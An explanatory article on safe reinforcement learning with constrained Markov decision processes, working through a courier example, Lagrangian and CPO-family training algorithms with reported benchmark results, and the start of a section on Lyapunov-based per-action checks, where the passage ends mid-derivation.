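# Safe reinforcement learning with constrained Markov decision processes, and the reward it takes as given

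## What does a constrained Markov decision process contain, and who supplies each part?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, the reward. It suits tasks where judging a behaviour is easier than working out the best behaviour in advance. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints, which are limits on harm, during training as well as in deployment.

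Most of this work uses a mathematical model called the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard account of its theory. The model comes from the control of engineered systems, where an operator might want to maximize a network's throughput while keeping delays under a bound. In safety work, the bound limits some measure of harm, such as the number of collisions.

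### Adding costs to a decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) give the chance of each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward function r(s, a) scores the step. The model also includes a starting distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each state, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

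The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the total reward over an episode. Since the policy and the world may both involve chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return:

J_r(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ]

Solving an ordinary MDP means finding a policy with the largest J_r(π). Some authors drop the discount and add up rewards over a fixed number of steps, or use the average reward per step.

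A CMDP has everything an MDP has, plus a cost function c(s, a), which scores each step for harm, and a cost limit d. The expected total cost J_c(π) has the same formula as the expected return, with c in place of r. The problem becomes:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π with J_c(π) ≤ d

If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost function and limit. A policy that stays within all the limits is feasible. The definition doesn't guarantee that a feasible policy exists, and authors usually assume that one does.

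Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from OpenAI, give two reasons against keeping a single score by subtracting a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. First, a designer who knows how much harm is tolerable cannot work out, before running the learning algorithm, which penalty will produce that amount. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and with too large a one the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not enforce the limit during training. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which reducing harm further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a penalty still reduces the score for any harm below it.

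### A courier with two routes

For example, a courier robot makes one choice per delivery. The fast route has reward 10 and expected cost 0.2. The slow route has reward 6 and cost 0. The limit d is 0.05.

Always going fast has an expected cost of 0.2, which is four times the limit of 0.05. The robot can stay within the limit by always going slow, but that uses none of the allowed cost. If it goes fast with probability p, its expected cost is 0.2p and its expected reward is 6 + 4p. The cost stays within the limit as long as p is at most a quarter, so the best policy goes fast a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 7.

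This need for a coin toss separates CMDPs from ordinary MDPs, where at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. The courier has only one constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomising with the presence of several. A blog post on Altman's results, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), contains another single-constraint case, in which the right amount of randomness also depends on where the agent starts. In the terms used here, an agent in a left-hand room can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent that starts in the right-hand room has no choice and receives a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Only the first step counts, and the limit on average cost is 0. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must always stay. If a quarter of episodes start on the right, their negative costs offset some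 moves in the others, and the agent may move right in a third of the episodes that start on the left. The limit applies to the average over starting points, so the agent may take more risk in the left-hand room when other episodes start somewhere safer.

### Solving a small problem exactly

Linear programming can solve a CMDP exactly when there are few states and actions and the transition probabilities are known. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them, and standard software solves it quickly.

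The trick is to stop searching over policies and search over how the agent spends its time. For each state and action let x(s, a) be the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action a in state s:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γ^t × Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

These shares, the occupancy measure, are never negative and add up to 1. Expected return is then a weighted sum of them, because (1 − γ) J_r(π) equals the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a), and the same goes for cost. The program reads:

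- maximise the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a);
- keep the sum of x(s, a) c(s, a) at or below (1 − γ) d;
- for every state, make the time spent there equal the time that flows in, from the starting distribution and from other states through P.

The last condition rules out impossible schedules, such as spending half the time in a room that the agent can seldom reach. The solution gives the policy π(a|s) as x(s, a) divided by the total time spent in s. For the courier, with a single decision and no discounting, the program is to maximise 10 x_fast + 6 x_slow, subject to x_fast + x_slow = 1 and 0.2 x_fast ≤ 0.05. The solution is x_fast = 0.25.

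The search does not need to consider policies that use memory of the past, because for each one, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure and so the same expected reward and cost. The blog post proves this by constructing the memoryless policy with the division just described.

An optimal policy needs little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages with K constraints, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar bound for discounted totals. For example, a courier with one cost limit would need to choose randomly at no more than one junction, even if there were thousands.

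An operator might still object to any randomness in a policy, since random actions are harder to explain and to hold someone accountable for. But the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one, and even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as problems grow. The proof in the blog post uses the old graph problem of whether a round trip exists that visits every point exactly once.

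### The multiplier as a price

The other classical route to a solution puts a price on cost. A Lagrange multiplier λ, zero or greater, is an amount of reward charged per unit of cost. With it one forms the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, maximising this over policies means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. For the courier, the fast route is then worth 10 − 0.2λ and the slow route is worth 6, so the two are equal at λ = 20.

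| Price λ | Fast route after penalty | Slow route after penalty | Best choice | Largest value of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6 | always fast | 8.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | any mixture | 7 |
| 30 | 4 | 6 | always slow | 7.5 |

The right multiplier minimizes the last column. Here the minimum is 7, at λ = 20, and the best feasible policy also has a reward of 7. Mathematicians call this agreement strong duality, or zero duality gap. It holds for finite CMDPs under mild conditions. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) extended the analysis to certain models with infinitely many states.

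The multiplier also measures how much expected reward the courier gains per unit increase in the limit d. If d rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the courier may go fast 30% of the time, and its expected reward rises by 0.2 to 7.2. The multiplier is therefore 0.2/0.01, or 20. If d were above 0.2, the limit would no longer bind and the multiplier would be 0.

Knowing that λ is 20 does not determine which route the courier should take, because every mixture of routes then scores 6, including always fast, which breaks the limit. An algorithm that solved the MDP with the correct multiplier could return either pure route, and no fixed penalty singles out the one-quarter mixture. For this reason the blog post calls the argument for merging reward and cost through the optimal multiplier "seriously flawed". It compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy breaks even against an opponent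 who plays at random, but only random play leaves that opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, the policy has to be one that would still be best if the multiplier could change in response. Training algorithms deal with this by adjusting the multiplier and the policy together, which brings its own complications.

### What an average limit permits

The courier's expected cost of 0.2 could stand for a one-in-five chance of a scrape with cost 1, or a one-in-500 chance of a serious accident with cost 100. The best policy either way is to go fast a quarter of the time. This leads to a scrape in 5% of episodes in the first case and a serious accident in 0.05% of episodes in the second. The expected cost is 0.05 in both cases, so they are identical in the CMDP.

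Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write a safety constraint and note that those built on expectations concern only averaged safety. Three common alternatives are stricter, or at least look at something other than the overall average:

- A per-state limit requires that in every state s the expected cost of the policy's next action is at most d.
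- A chance constraint requires that the probability of a total cost of C or more is at most some small number.
- A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes, for instance the worst 1%.

Applied to the courier's two cases, these measures come apart.

| Measure | Scrape: cost 1 in 5% of episodes | Accident: cost 100 in 0.05% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
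| Expected total cost | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a cost of 1 or more | 5% | 0.05% |
| Probability of a cost of 50 or more | 0 | 0.05% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 5 |

A chance constraint that allows any collision in at most 1% of episodes would rule out the scrapes and permit the accidents. CVaR more sensibly rates the accidents as worse, but only if the designer looks far enough into the tail. At 5%, it gives both cases the same value. Choosing the formula and its parameters therefore involves judging which harms matter.

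A per-state limit would not stop the courier's coin toss either, since the expected cost at its one decision is still 0.05. Stopping it requires a limit that holds with certainty at every step, which rules out the fast route and lowers the expected reward from 7 to 6. Wachi and colleagues write that constraints that must hold with probability 1 give more safety and generally less reward. The mathematics also gets harder, because risk measures such as CVaR often do not fit the linear program.

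In one common case, limiting the average cost also limits the probability of failure. If c is 1 on entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, the expected total cost is the expected number of such entries. The probability of at least one entry cannot exceed that number, so a limit of 0.05 on the expected total cost keeps the probability of any failure to at most 5%.

### What a person must supply

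The learning algorithm finds the policy and, in some methods, the multiplier. The rest of the problem has to be in place before learning starts. Apart from the states and actions themselves, a person must provide:

- **The reward r**, a number for every step that stands for progress on the task.
- **The cost c**, one function for each kind of harm that is to count.
- **The limit d**, which Ray and colleagues call "a human-selected hyperparameter", together with the form of constraint that it belongs to.
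- **Often a model of the dynamics.** The linear program needs P in full, and many methods that check single actions need at least a rough prediction of what each action leads to.
- **Often a baseline policy**, known to be feasible. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that guarantees of safety during learning typically need an extra assumption of this kind.

The cost function and its limit are hard to choose. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a loose cost function may fail to keep the agent safe while it learns, and that a limit of zero or below may ruin its performance on the task.

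The people who build research benchmarks do this work before the algorithm runs. Safety Gym, the set of simulated environments that Ray and colleagues released with their paper, has robots that must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. After every action, the simulator's step function returns the next observation, the reward, a flag for the end of the episode and a record of extra information. That record contains a separate cost for each kind of unsafe contact and one overall cost, which by default is 1 if something unsafe happened and 0 if not. Because the simulator supplies these costs, an agent trained there never has to find out what counts as harm. Safety Gym leaves the cost limit d to the human designer.

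The designers also decided what incurs a cost. In the easier of the two constrained goal-reaching tasks, the scene contains a vase that the robot can hit at no cost, while in the harder one, vases are among the things it has to avoid.

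## How do training algorithms hold a policy to its cost limit?

Linear programming needs a full list of states and actions and the probabilities that connect them. Nobody has such a list for a walking robot, whose state is dozens of continuous measurements and whose actions are forces at its joints. Researchers usually represent such a robot's policy as a neural network with thousands of adjustable parameters, θ, and improve it in rounds. In round k, the agent runs its current policy π_k and records the rewards and costs, which the algorithm uses to compute the next policy, π_{k+1}.

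An algorithm can apply the cost limit d during training by penalizing cost and adjusting the weight of the penalty as training proceeds. Alternatively, it can restrict each policy update so that the new policy should already satisfy the limit.

### Correcting the price of cost

The Lagrangian method, also known as primal-dual optimisation, searches for the policy and the multiplier λ at the same time. With λ fixed, it changes the policy so as to increase J_r(π) − λ J_c(π). Then it moves λ in proportion to the violation:

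λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + α (J_c(π_k) − d))

Here α is a step size. The penalty on cost rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

The price takes time to reach the right value, and the policy can break the limit in the meantime. The courier robot's fast route earns 10 at an expected cost of 0.2, its slow route earns 6 at no cost, and the limit is 0.05. The routes are equally good at a price of 20. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 20, and the robot adopts the best policy for the current price in every round. At a price of 0 it always takes the fast route, which exceeds the limit by 0.15, so the price rises by 20 × 0.15, or 3. It still takes the fast route at prices of 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. Seven successive policies therefore have an expected cost of four times the limit before the price reaches 21 and the robot switches to the slow route. If it makes 100 deliveries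 with each policy and the cost counts scrapes, those 700 deliveries cause about 140 scrapes, but the limit allows only 35.

The price then falls by 1 per round, because the slow route leaves the whole limit of 0.05 unused. If the robot keeps to the slow route when the two are tied, it goes fast again at a price of 19, which raises the price to 22. The price then repeats the cycle 22, 21, 20, 19, and the robot goes fast in one round out of four. Averaged over a cycle, this is exactly the optimal mixture. But the robot never has the optimal policy in any single round, because its cost is always either four times the limit or zero. Someone who stopped training at an arbitrary moment would have a one-in-four chance of deploying the unsafe policy.

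Changing the step size α does not solve the problem. With α at 2, the Lagrange multiplier grows by 0.3 per round and the robot breaks the limit for 67 rounds. With α at 200, a single unsafe round raises the multiplier to 30, but it then swings between 10 and 40. Starting with a very high multiplier avoids the early violations but reduces reward. If it started at 1,000, with α back at 20, the robot would spend about 980 rounds on the slow route before the multiplier fell to 20.

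A neural network changes gradually, so its policy doesn't flip between extremes as the courier's does. But the policy also takes time to respond to a new penalty weight, and the weight may move too far before the policy's behaviour changes.

### Predicting the cost of a policy before running it

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every policy during training close to the cost limit, including the last. CPO has to judge whether a new policy will meet the limit using only data from the old one.

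It does this with the cost advantage A_c(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s, and then continuing with π_k, compared with following π_k from the start. The difference in total cost between a new policy π′ and the old one is exactly

J_c(π′) − J_c(π_k) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_c(s, a)

where the average runs over the states that π′ visits and the actions that π′ takes there. The actions are easy to handle, because the algorithm can reweight the recorded ones by how much more or less likely π′ is to take them. The states are harder. A courier that turns into the old town more often will meet more of the old town's junctions, and the old record contains few of them.

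CPO uses the old policy's states anyway. The resulting estimate, the surrogate, is accurate for small changes, and Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on its error. Their argument runs as follows:

- In each state, measure how far the two policies' action probabilities differ by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Let D be its average over the states that the old policy visits.
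- The shares of discounted time spent in the various states then differ by at most 2γD/(1 − γ) in total. Different actions lead to different states, where the policies may differ again, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for this build-up.
- Let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. Using the wrong states can then distort the predicted cost by at most ε/(1 − γ) times the difference in the time shares.

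Together these give

J_c(π′) ≤ J_c(π_k) + surrogate + 2γεD/(1 − γ)²

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward. An algorithm could maximise that bound while keeping the upper bound on cost below d. If it started from a feasible policy, it would never break the limit or reduce expected reward. However, when γ is close to 1, the last term is so large that the policy would hardly change.

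CPO therefore drops the error term and limits the size of the change directly. Each update solves this problem:

- maximise the average reward advantage A_r(s, a);
- keep J_c(π_k) plus the surrogate at or below d;
- keep the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old policies at or below δ.

The KL divergence also measures how much two probability distributions differ, and total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Policies that satisfy the last condition form the trust region, the neighbourhood in which the algorithm relies on its predictions. CPO takes this idea from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a widely used algorithm for problems without constraints.

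### A bound larger than any possible cost

Putting the trust region into the earlier inequality gives the worst case for one CPO update:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

With a discount of 0.99, a trust region δ of 0.01 and a maximum expected cost advantage ε of 1, the permitted excess over the cost limit is 0.141 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. If no step costs more than 1, even a policy that violates the rule at every step forever has a discounted total of at most 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, which is far less than the excess the bound permits. Achiam and colleagues used a discount of 0.995 and the same trust region in their experiments, which makes the permitted excess about 5,600 for the same ε. Their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 in the first example would require a δ about two million times smaller.

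ε can be well below 1. The old policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero in every state, so ε shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one everywhere. But ε depends on the worst state, whereas the trust region restricts only the average change across states. A large change in a rarely visited state could stay within the trust region and still leave ε large.

In the formula, cutting δ to a quarter halves the permitted excess over the limit d, and doubling the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) roughly quadruples it. The excess doesn't accumulate from round to round, because every update that has a solution applies the limit d again, regardless of the previous result. These guarantees assume exact averages and an exact solution to each update. A working implementation has neither, so anyone deciding whether to trust CPO on a real machine would have to rely on measurements.

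### How CPO computes a step

To make the update affordable, CPO replaces the curves by simpler shapes near the current parameters. It treats reward and cost as changing in straight lines, with slopes g and b, and it treats the KL divergence as a quadratic function. For a change x in the parameters, the problem becomes:

maximise g·x subject to e + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ

Here e is the current excess J_c(π_k) − d, which is negative when the policy is under the limit. The matrix H measures how much each combination of parameter changes alters the policy's behaviour.

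Searching over thousands of parameters is slow, so CPO solves the dual problem, which with one constraint has only two unknowns. They are the price λ on cost and a price η on changing the policy. The step is then

x = (1/η) H⁻¹(g − λb), with λ = max(0, (ηe + g·H⁻¹b)/(b·H⁻¹b))

The weight on cost is high when the policy is far over the limit, or when the changes that raise reward also raise cost. For a single constraint, Achiam and colleagues derive a formula for the whole solution. The matrix H is too big to invert, so they use the conjugate gradient method, which approximates products such as H⁻¹g without computing the inverse.

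To illustrate the update, suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising either by one unit raises reward by 1. Raising the first by one unit also raises cost by 1, but the second doesn't affect cost. The trust region allows a step of length 0.2.

| Current cost | Change in parameter 1 | Change in parameter 2 | Predicted change in reward | Price λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the limit | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.28 | 0 |
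| 0.1 below | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.27 | 0.42 |
| At the limit | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 above | −0.10 | +0.17 | +0.07 | 1.58 |
| 0.3 above | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | no solution |

When a policy's cost is far below the limit, constrained policy optimization (CPO) updates the policy as an unconstrained algorithm would. At the limit, it makes only changes that increase reward without increasing cost. CPO recalculates the weight it puts on cost from each round's data, whereas the Lagrangian method carries its weight over from the previous round and adjusts it slowly.

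In the last row, no step inside the trust region can bring the cost back to the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step that reduces cost as far as the trust region allows, regardless of the effect on reward.

The straight-line predictions may still be wrong after either kind of step, so a backtracking line search shortens the step until, by estimates from the recorded data, it satisfies the original surrogate constraint and stays within the trust region.

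Achiam and colleagues also use cost shaping to add a safety margin. In most of their tasks, the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so it doesn't rise as the agent approaches an unsafe state. They train a second network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 or 20, depending on the task) and add this probability to the cost. CPO then limits the larger, smoother total.

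### CPO's own experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running fast along a circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip through the middle. For the four-legged "ant" robot, the circle is 20 units across and the strip is 6 units wide. The strip has no walls, so only the cost marks its edges. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

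They trained a simple point mass and the ant on both tasks, and a humanoid with a 102-number state on Circle only. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Each result is an average over training runs with different random seeds, 5 for the point mass and 10 for each of the other agents. Unconstrained TRPO exceeded the limits in these environments, which confirmed that the limits conflicted with the reward.

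The main comparison was between CPO and primal-dual optimisation, which used the same trust-region updates but set the multiplier differently. CPO held its cost close to the limit in all five environments, and almost exactly at the limit in the two with the point mass. Primal-dual optimisation usually ended with a policy inside the limit, but often overshot or undershot it during training. In Ant-Circle its cost looked acceptable until about iteration 350, but only because the ant had not yet learned to run. Once it did, the penalty needed to keep it in the strip rose faster than the multiplier could, and the cost spiked.

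Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limit but could reduce its reward substantially. The result also depended on the step size α. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which worked better.

Another test used a fixed penalty in Ant-Circle. With a coefficient of 1, the ants collected reward but incurred massive costs, and with a coefficient of 5 they avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. Any usable coefficient therefore lay between 1 and 5. This illustrates Ray and colleagues' first objection to fixed penalties.

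Except in Point-Gather, the cost curves in the main comparison show the shaped cost, since that is what the algorithms were limiting. Achiam and colleagues checked the true cost in a separate test and found that CPO came close to satisfying the limit without shaping, and that shaping removed almost all of the remaining error. CPO also needed tuning. With the default way of estimating cost advantages, it greatly overestimated the slope of the cost for the more complex robots and took unsafe steps, so the team searched for a better setting. These experiments support the claim that CPO controls average cost well in simple simulated tasks with one constraint, and much better than the worst-case formula guarantees.

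### Simpler and faster updates

Much of the later work keeps CPO's surrogate and changes how the algorithm solves for the update. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trace CPO's errors to three sources: limited samples, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, avoids the last two.

FOCOPS first asks what the best update would be if the policy could be any rule at all, not just one that the network can represent. That problem has a neat solution:

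π*(a|s) is proportional to π_k(a|s) × exp((A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a))/τ)

The new policy takes an action more often than the old one did if the action's reward advantage exceeds its cost advantage multiplied by the price. A higher temperature τ makes the change in probabilities smaller. Suppose a courier takes the fast route half the time, and that route has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.1. At the correct price of 20, the priced cost advantage is also 2, so the policy doesn't change. At a price of 30, the probability of taking the fast route falls to 45% if the temperature is 10, and to 12% if it is 1.

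FOCOPS then trains the network to approximate π* by gradient descent, skipping any sampled state where the network has already changed too much. π* satisfies CPO's worst-case bound, but the network only approximates π*. In principle, the multiplier λ comes from solving a dual problem, as in CPO. In practice that takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues adjust λ after each round with essentially the Lagrangian rule. FOCOPS thus combines a multiplier that carries over from earlier rounds with an update that stays close to the old policy.

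The experiments compared the method with CPO and with two Lagrangian methods, one built on TRPO and the other on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. Each method ran with ten random seeds per task. In six tasks, a robot had to walk or swim under a speed limit of half the speed that an unconstrained agent reached. The other two were versions of the Circle task with a cost limit of 50.

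| Method | Speed-limit tasks with final cost over the limit | Reward, Humanoid | Reward, Walker | Reward, Ant-Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 1 of 6 | 471 | 2,074 | 637 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 4 of 6 | 4,062 | 1,153 | 417 |
| CPO | 0 of 6 | 3,953 | 1,040 | 391 |
| FOCOPS | 2 of 6 | 4,530 | 2,486 | 966 |

FOCOPS had the highest reward in five of the six speed-limit tasks and in both Circle tasks. It exceeded the limit twice, by about 0.2% and 3%, whereas TRPO with a multiplier went over by up to 17%. CPO was the only method whose average final cost stayed below every speed limit, but it often earned less reward as a result. On Walker it earned less than half as much reward as FOCOPS while also incurring less cost. An operator might still prefer CPO if the limit were a legal maximum.

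Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) updates the policy in two steps. It takes a full TRPO step for reward, ignoring cost, and then projects the result onto the nearest policy whose cost, by the straight-line prediction, is within the limit. In the two-parameter example, a policy exactly at its limit would first move by +0.14 in both parameters, and the projection would then undo the change in the first parameter. The predicted gain in reward is 0.14, compared with 0.20 for CPO. A policy 0.3 over the limit would end up at −0.30 and +0.14. PCPO therefore needs no separate recovery step, but the projected point can lie well outside the trust region, where the predictions are less reliable.

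Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) present *GUARD*, a benchmark that implements eight algorithms on the same foundation. They write that CPO and PCPO both have theoretical bounds on lost reward and constraint violation, while TRPO with a multiplier has no guarantee of satisfying the constraint. According to Zhang and colleagues, though, PCPO's published results do not consistently beat CPO's.

### Damping the multiplier

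*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the Lagrangian method as a control engineering problem. The usual multiplier is the running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. A thermostat that responds only to accumulated past error overshoots because it keeps heating until enough error of the opposite sign has built up, and the multiplier overshoots in the same way.

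Stooke and colleagues add the two other terms of a standard PID controller. The proportional term responds to the size of the present violation, and the derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing. The multiplier then has roughly the form

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise in cost)

With K_I still at 20 and K_P at 100, the courier's multiplier would be 18 after one unsafe policy and 21 after two, so it would slow down after two unsafe rounds rather than seven. It would then speed up again at once, because the proportional term turns negative as soon as the cost drops to zero. This controller suits the courier poorly because the courier jumps between extremes. A network's behaviour changes gradually, so the extra terms can raise the multiplier before much excess has accumulated and lower it before the policy becomes too cautious.

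Stooke and colleagues report that the change reduced oscillation and violations and set a new state of the art in Safety Gym. It also made the results less sensitive to settings and added little complexity to the method. They also introduce a way to keep the controller from being affected by the relative scales of reward and cost, since a penalty weight that suits one scale would not work on another.

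*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary TRPO multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it. But 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID control, compared with 64 without it. The controller responds only to the average cost, so it isn't designed to reduce the cost of the worst episodes.

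### Approaching the limit from inside

Another family of methods tries to keep the policy from reaching the limit too early. These methods classically add a logarithmic barrier to the objective, such as (1/t) × log(d − J_c(π)), which falls towards minus infinity as the policy's expected cost J_c(π) rises to the limit d. A larger t makes the barrier weaker.

The barrier keeps the policy within the cost limit by making it more cautious than the limit requires. With t = 1, the courier would never take the fast route. With t = 10, it would take it 22.5% of the time, and this share reaches the optimal 25% only in the limit, as t increases and the barrier weakens. Training with a fixed t therefore solves a slightly different problem from the original one.

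Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, put the barrier into the trust region instead. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, measures the distance between policies by the KL divergence plus a term that depends on the share u of the remaining allowance that an update is predicted to use:

barrier term = −u − log(1 − u)

Using a tenth of the allowance adds only 0.005 to the distance, half adds 0.19, and nine-tenths adds 1.4. Using all of it makes the distance infinite, so every policy in the trust region is predicted to be safe. As the allowance shrinks, so does the permitted increase in cost, and the policy can approach the limit without a permanent barrier pushing it away. Its route lies close to the central path, the series of best solutions as a barrier gradually fades.

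C-TRPO inherits TRPO's heavy computation, and it needs a recovery procedure if the policy does get outside the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, offer a cheaper version, C3PO, that adds one penalty to the standard PPO objective. If m is the remaining allowance d − J_c(π_k), the update maximises

average reward advantage − κ × max(0, average cost advantage − min(m, wm))

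The fraction w was 0.05 in the experiments, so a policy inside the limit can use 5% of its remaining allowance in each round without a penalty. If it uses the full 5% every round, about half of the original allowance is left after 14 rounds. If a policy is already over the limit, m is negative and the formula penalises the policy unless its cost returns fully to d.

Penalizing all cost at a fixed rate failed for the courier, but a fixed penalty κ can work here because it applies only to expected cost above the limit. With a limit of 0.05 and κ = 30, the optimal mixture, going fast a quarter of the time, scores 7, while always going slow scores 6 and always going fast scores 5.5. The optimal mixture scores strictly higher than any other policy for any κ above the correct multiplier of 20. Milosevic and colleagues prove the general version of this result for convex problems, but training a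 neural network is not a convex problem.

The C3PO paper distinguishes safe exploration, in which every policy during training must respect the cost limit, from safe convergence, in which only the final policy must. C3PO aims mainly for safe convergence. The paper still argues that staying within the limit from early in training can raise the final reward, because a policy that reaches the boundary too soon may move along it to a mediocre solution. The evidence comes from four movement and four navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps per run.

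| Method | Tasks with mean final cost below 25 | Highest mean final cost |
|---|---|---|
| C3PO | 6 of 8 | 53.4 |
| C-TRPO | 6 of 8 | 34.0 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 5 of 8 | 33.3 |
| PPO with an ordinary multiplier | 4 of 8 | 39.2 |
| CPO | 3 of 8 | 33.5 |

The count of failures makes CPO look worse than it was, because two of its five failures exceeded the limit of 25 by less than 1. On one of these its mean cost was 25.1, with a spread of 11.3. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. C3PO had the highest reward of the five methods on the pushing task, and the highest reward of the methods within the limit on two of the movement tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it got a reward of 2,458 at a cost of 13.3, leaving nearly half of the allowed cost unused, while PPO with an ordinary multiplier got 3,033 and still stayed under the limit.

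In CarButton, where a car has to press buttons among obstacles, only the PID version ended below the limit, and its reward was −1.2. C3PO earned a reward of 2.3 but incurred more than twice the permitted cost. C-TRPO also ended over the limit, despite the theoretical claim that its trust regions contain only safe policies. That claim depends on predicting costs correctly, and C-TRPO, like CPO, predicts them from samples and learned estimates.

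A cost limit of 25 allows a fair number of violations. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) considers tasks in which the only acceptable cost is zero. It reports that existing methods that work without a model of the environment often either fail to get close to zero or become too cautious. Its algorithm combines the best update direction for reducing cost with the best one for raising reward. It adjusts the mix at each update so that the policy always gets a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction.

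Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, also move the policy toward the feasible region gradually. They argue that forcing it straight in causes instability early in training, when the policy has little information about where the region's boundary lies. Like FOCOPS, SafeMPO first solves for an ideal policy without regard to what the network can represent, then trains the network to copy it. The ideal policy only has to move closer to the feasible region in each round. Mattick and colleagues prove that such updates converge to the feasible region, and report results as good as or better than those of highly tuned competitors. A policy that starts over the cost limit may still exceed it for many rounds.

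## How can each action be checked before it is taken?

CPO and related methods limit a policy's average cost over all the states it visits, so a policy can meet the limit and still take dangerous actions in a state it seldom reaches. Another approach is to restrict the agent's choice of action in each state, strictly enough to ensure that the policy meets the overall cost limit.

Each action can be checked with a Lyapunov function or a shield, two methods that the phrase "Lyapunov shielding" can conflate. A Lyapunov function gives each state a budget of expected future cost, which restricts how often the agent may take a risky action there. A shield is a component outside the learner that removes or replaces actions that would break a written safety rule. An agent constrained by a Lyapunov function can still take a dangerous action occasionally if the average cost stays within the budget,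 whereas a classical shield blocks that action every time.

### A budget for every state

Engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system is stable. Such a function assigns each state a number, similar to an energy level, that never rises as the system runs. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to CMDPs, using expected future cost in place of energy.

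Let L(s) be the budget in state s. It is never negative, it is zero once the episode ends, and in the starting state it is at most the cost limit d. A policy may use any mixture of actions that satisfies this condition in every state:

expected immediate cost + expected budget in the next state ≤ L(s)

The local condition is enough to keep the policy within the overall limit. In the starting state s_0, it gives

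L(s_0) ≥ E[c_0] + E[L(s_1)]

where c_0 is the cost of the first step. In the next state, it gives E[L(s_1)] ≥ E[c_1] + E[L(s_2)]. Substituting this into the first line produces

L(s_0) ≥ E[c_0 + c_1] + E[L(s_2)]

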